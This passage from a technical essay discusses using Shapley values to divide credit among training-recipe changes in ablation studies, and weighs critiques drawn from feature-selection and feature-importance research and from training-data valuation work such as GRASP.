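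The first calculation correctly describes the chosen configuration, whose improvement came mainly from a better learning rate. Only the second shows that a developer could have improved momentum instead, but it requires a new search for good settings for every combination. To reduce this searching, Wever and colleagues suggest using a model that predicts scores from earlier runs, although its prediction errors would affect how credit is divided.

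### Fair credit and the decision to keep a change

Dividing the credit for an existing gain is a different problem from choosing which changes to keep. Suppose a recipe contains the two duplicate fixes from the table of invented pairs and a third change that always adds 4 points. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 4. A developer who can keep only two changes and picks those with the highest values would keep both duplicates and gain 10 points. Keeping one duplicate and the third change would gain 14.

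Researchers have debated the same issue in feature selection, the choice of a model's inputs. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use simple counterexamples to argue that the four axioms may work against the goals of selection. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that selection must avoid redundancy, since otherwise one could select everything. The symmetry axiom instead gives duplicate changes equal credit, even though a developer needs only one of them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a selection method returns a best subset, while the Shapley axioms describe how to divide a total, so they do not apply directly to selection.

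Other critics question whether the division is meaningful even as a measure of importance. *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive when inputs interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. For training changes, a Shapley value at least has a clear unit, such as accuracy points, and a clear definition as an average over orders. But the objection still applies to mixing's 0.74 points, which are not the effect of adding mixing to any particular recipe. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an example in which every input gets the same credit, regardless of its value. Similarly, if five changes work only when all are present, each gets a fifth of the gain, although removing any one would lose all of it.

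*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant inputs, but this common criticism applies less to ablations. The problem can arise because some versions spread credit among correlated inputs, even if the model does not use all of them. In a controlled ablation, the developer switches each change on and off directly, so there are no such correlations. Apart from noise, a change that never affects the score gets no credit.

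There is also evidence that Shapley values can help developers decide what to investigate first. Wever and colleagues used their Shapley-based method to select the two most important training settings, then tuned only those two. This worked better than tuning the two settings chosen by an older method based on how much each setting makes scores vary. The result does not show whether a developer can safely remove changes with low values, because the experiment did not test this.

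Wang and colleagues found that the Shapley values of training examples change sign less often than leave-one-out scores when the rest of the training data changes. A leave-one-out score drops sharply when a similar example is present, much as the measured benefit of a training change disappears when the recipe contains a duplicate. Their theoretical argument assumes that an example's influence shrinks as the dataset grows. Training changes do not always follow this pattern. Under the GPT-4 judge, length normalisation produced a larger gain after mixing than alone.

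*GRASP* (2026), which also studies training examples, found that adding up a separate score for each example predicted the ranking of subsets poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was only 0.086, and including interactions raised it to 0.360. If training changes behave similarly, a developer who ranks whole recipes by adding up separate values could choose badly.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of changes. A developer who has all those scores can choose a recipe by comparing them directly and repeating the leading few with new seeds, so Shapley values don't help with that choice. They can still help explain a published gain or decide which kind of improvement deserves more research.

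Shapley values may also help a developer who wants to add a published change to a recipe that nobody has tested. The change's average gain over many combinations could be a better guide than its gain over the original baseline. But the Shapley average gives equal weight to every possible number of earlier changes, from none to all the others. A developer whose recipe already includes many changes would care more about what the new one adds late in the order, and can measure that with one new run if the recipe already has a score.
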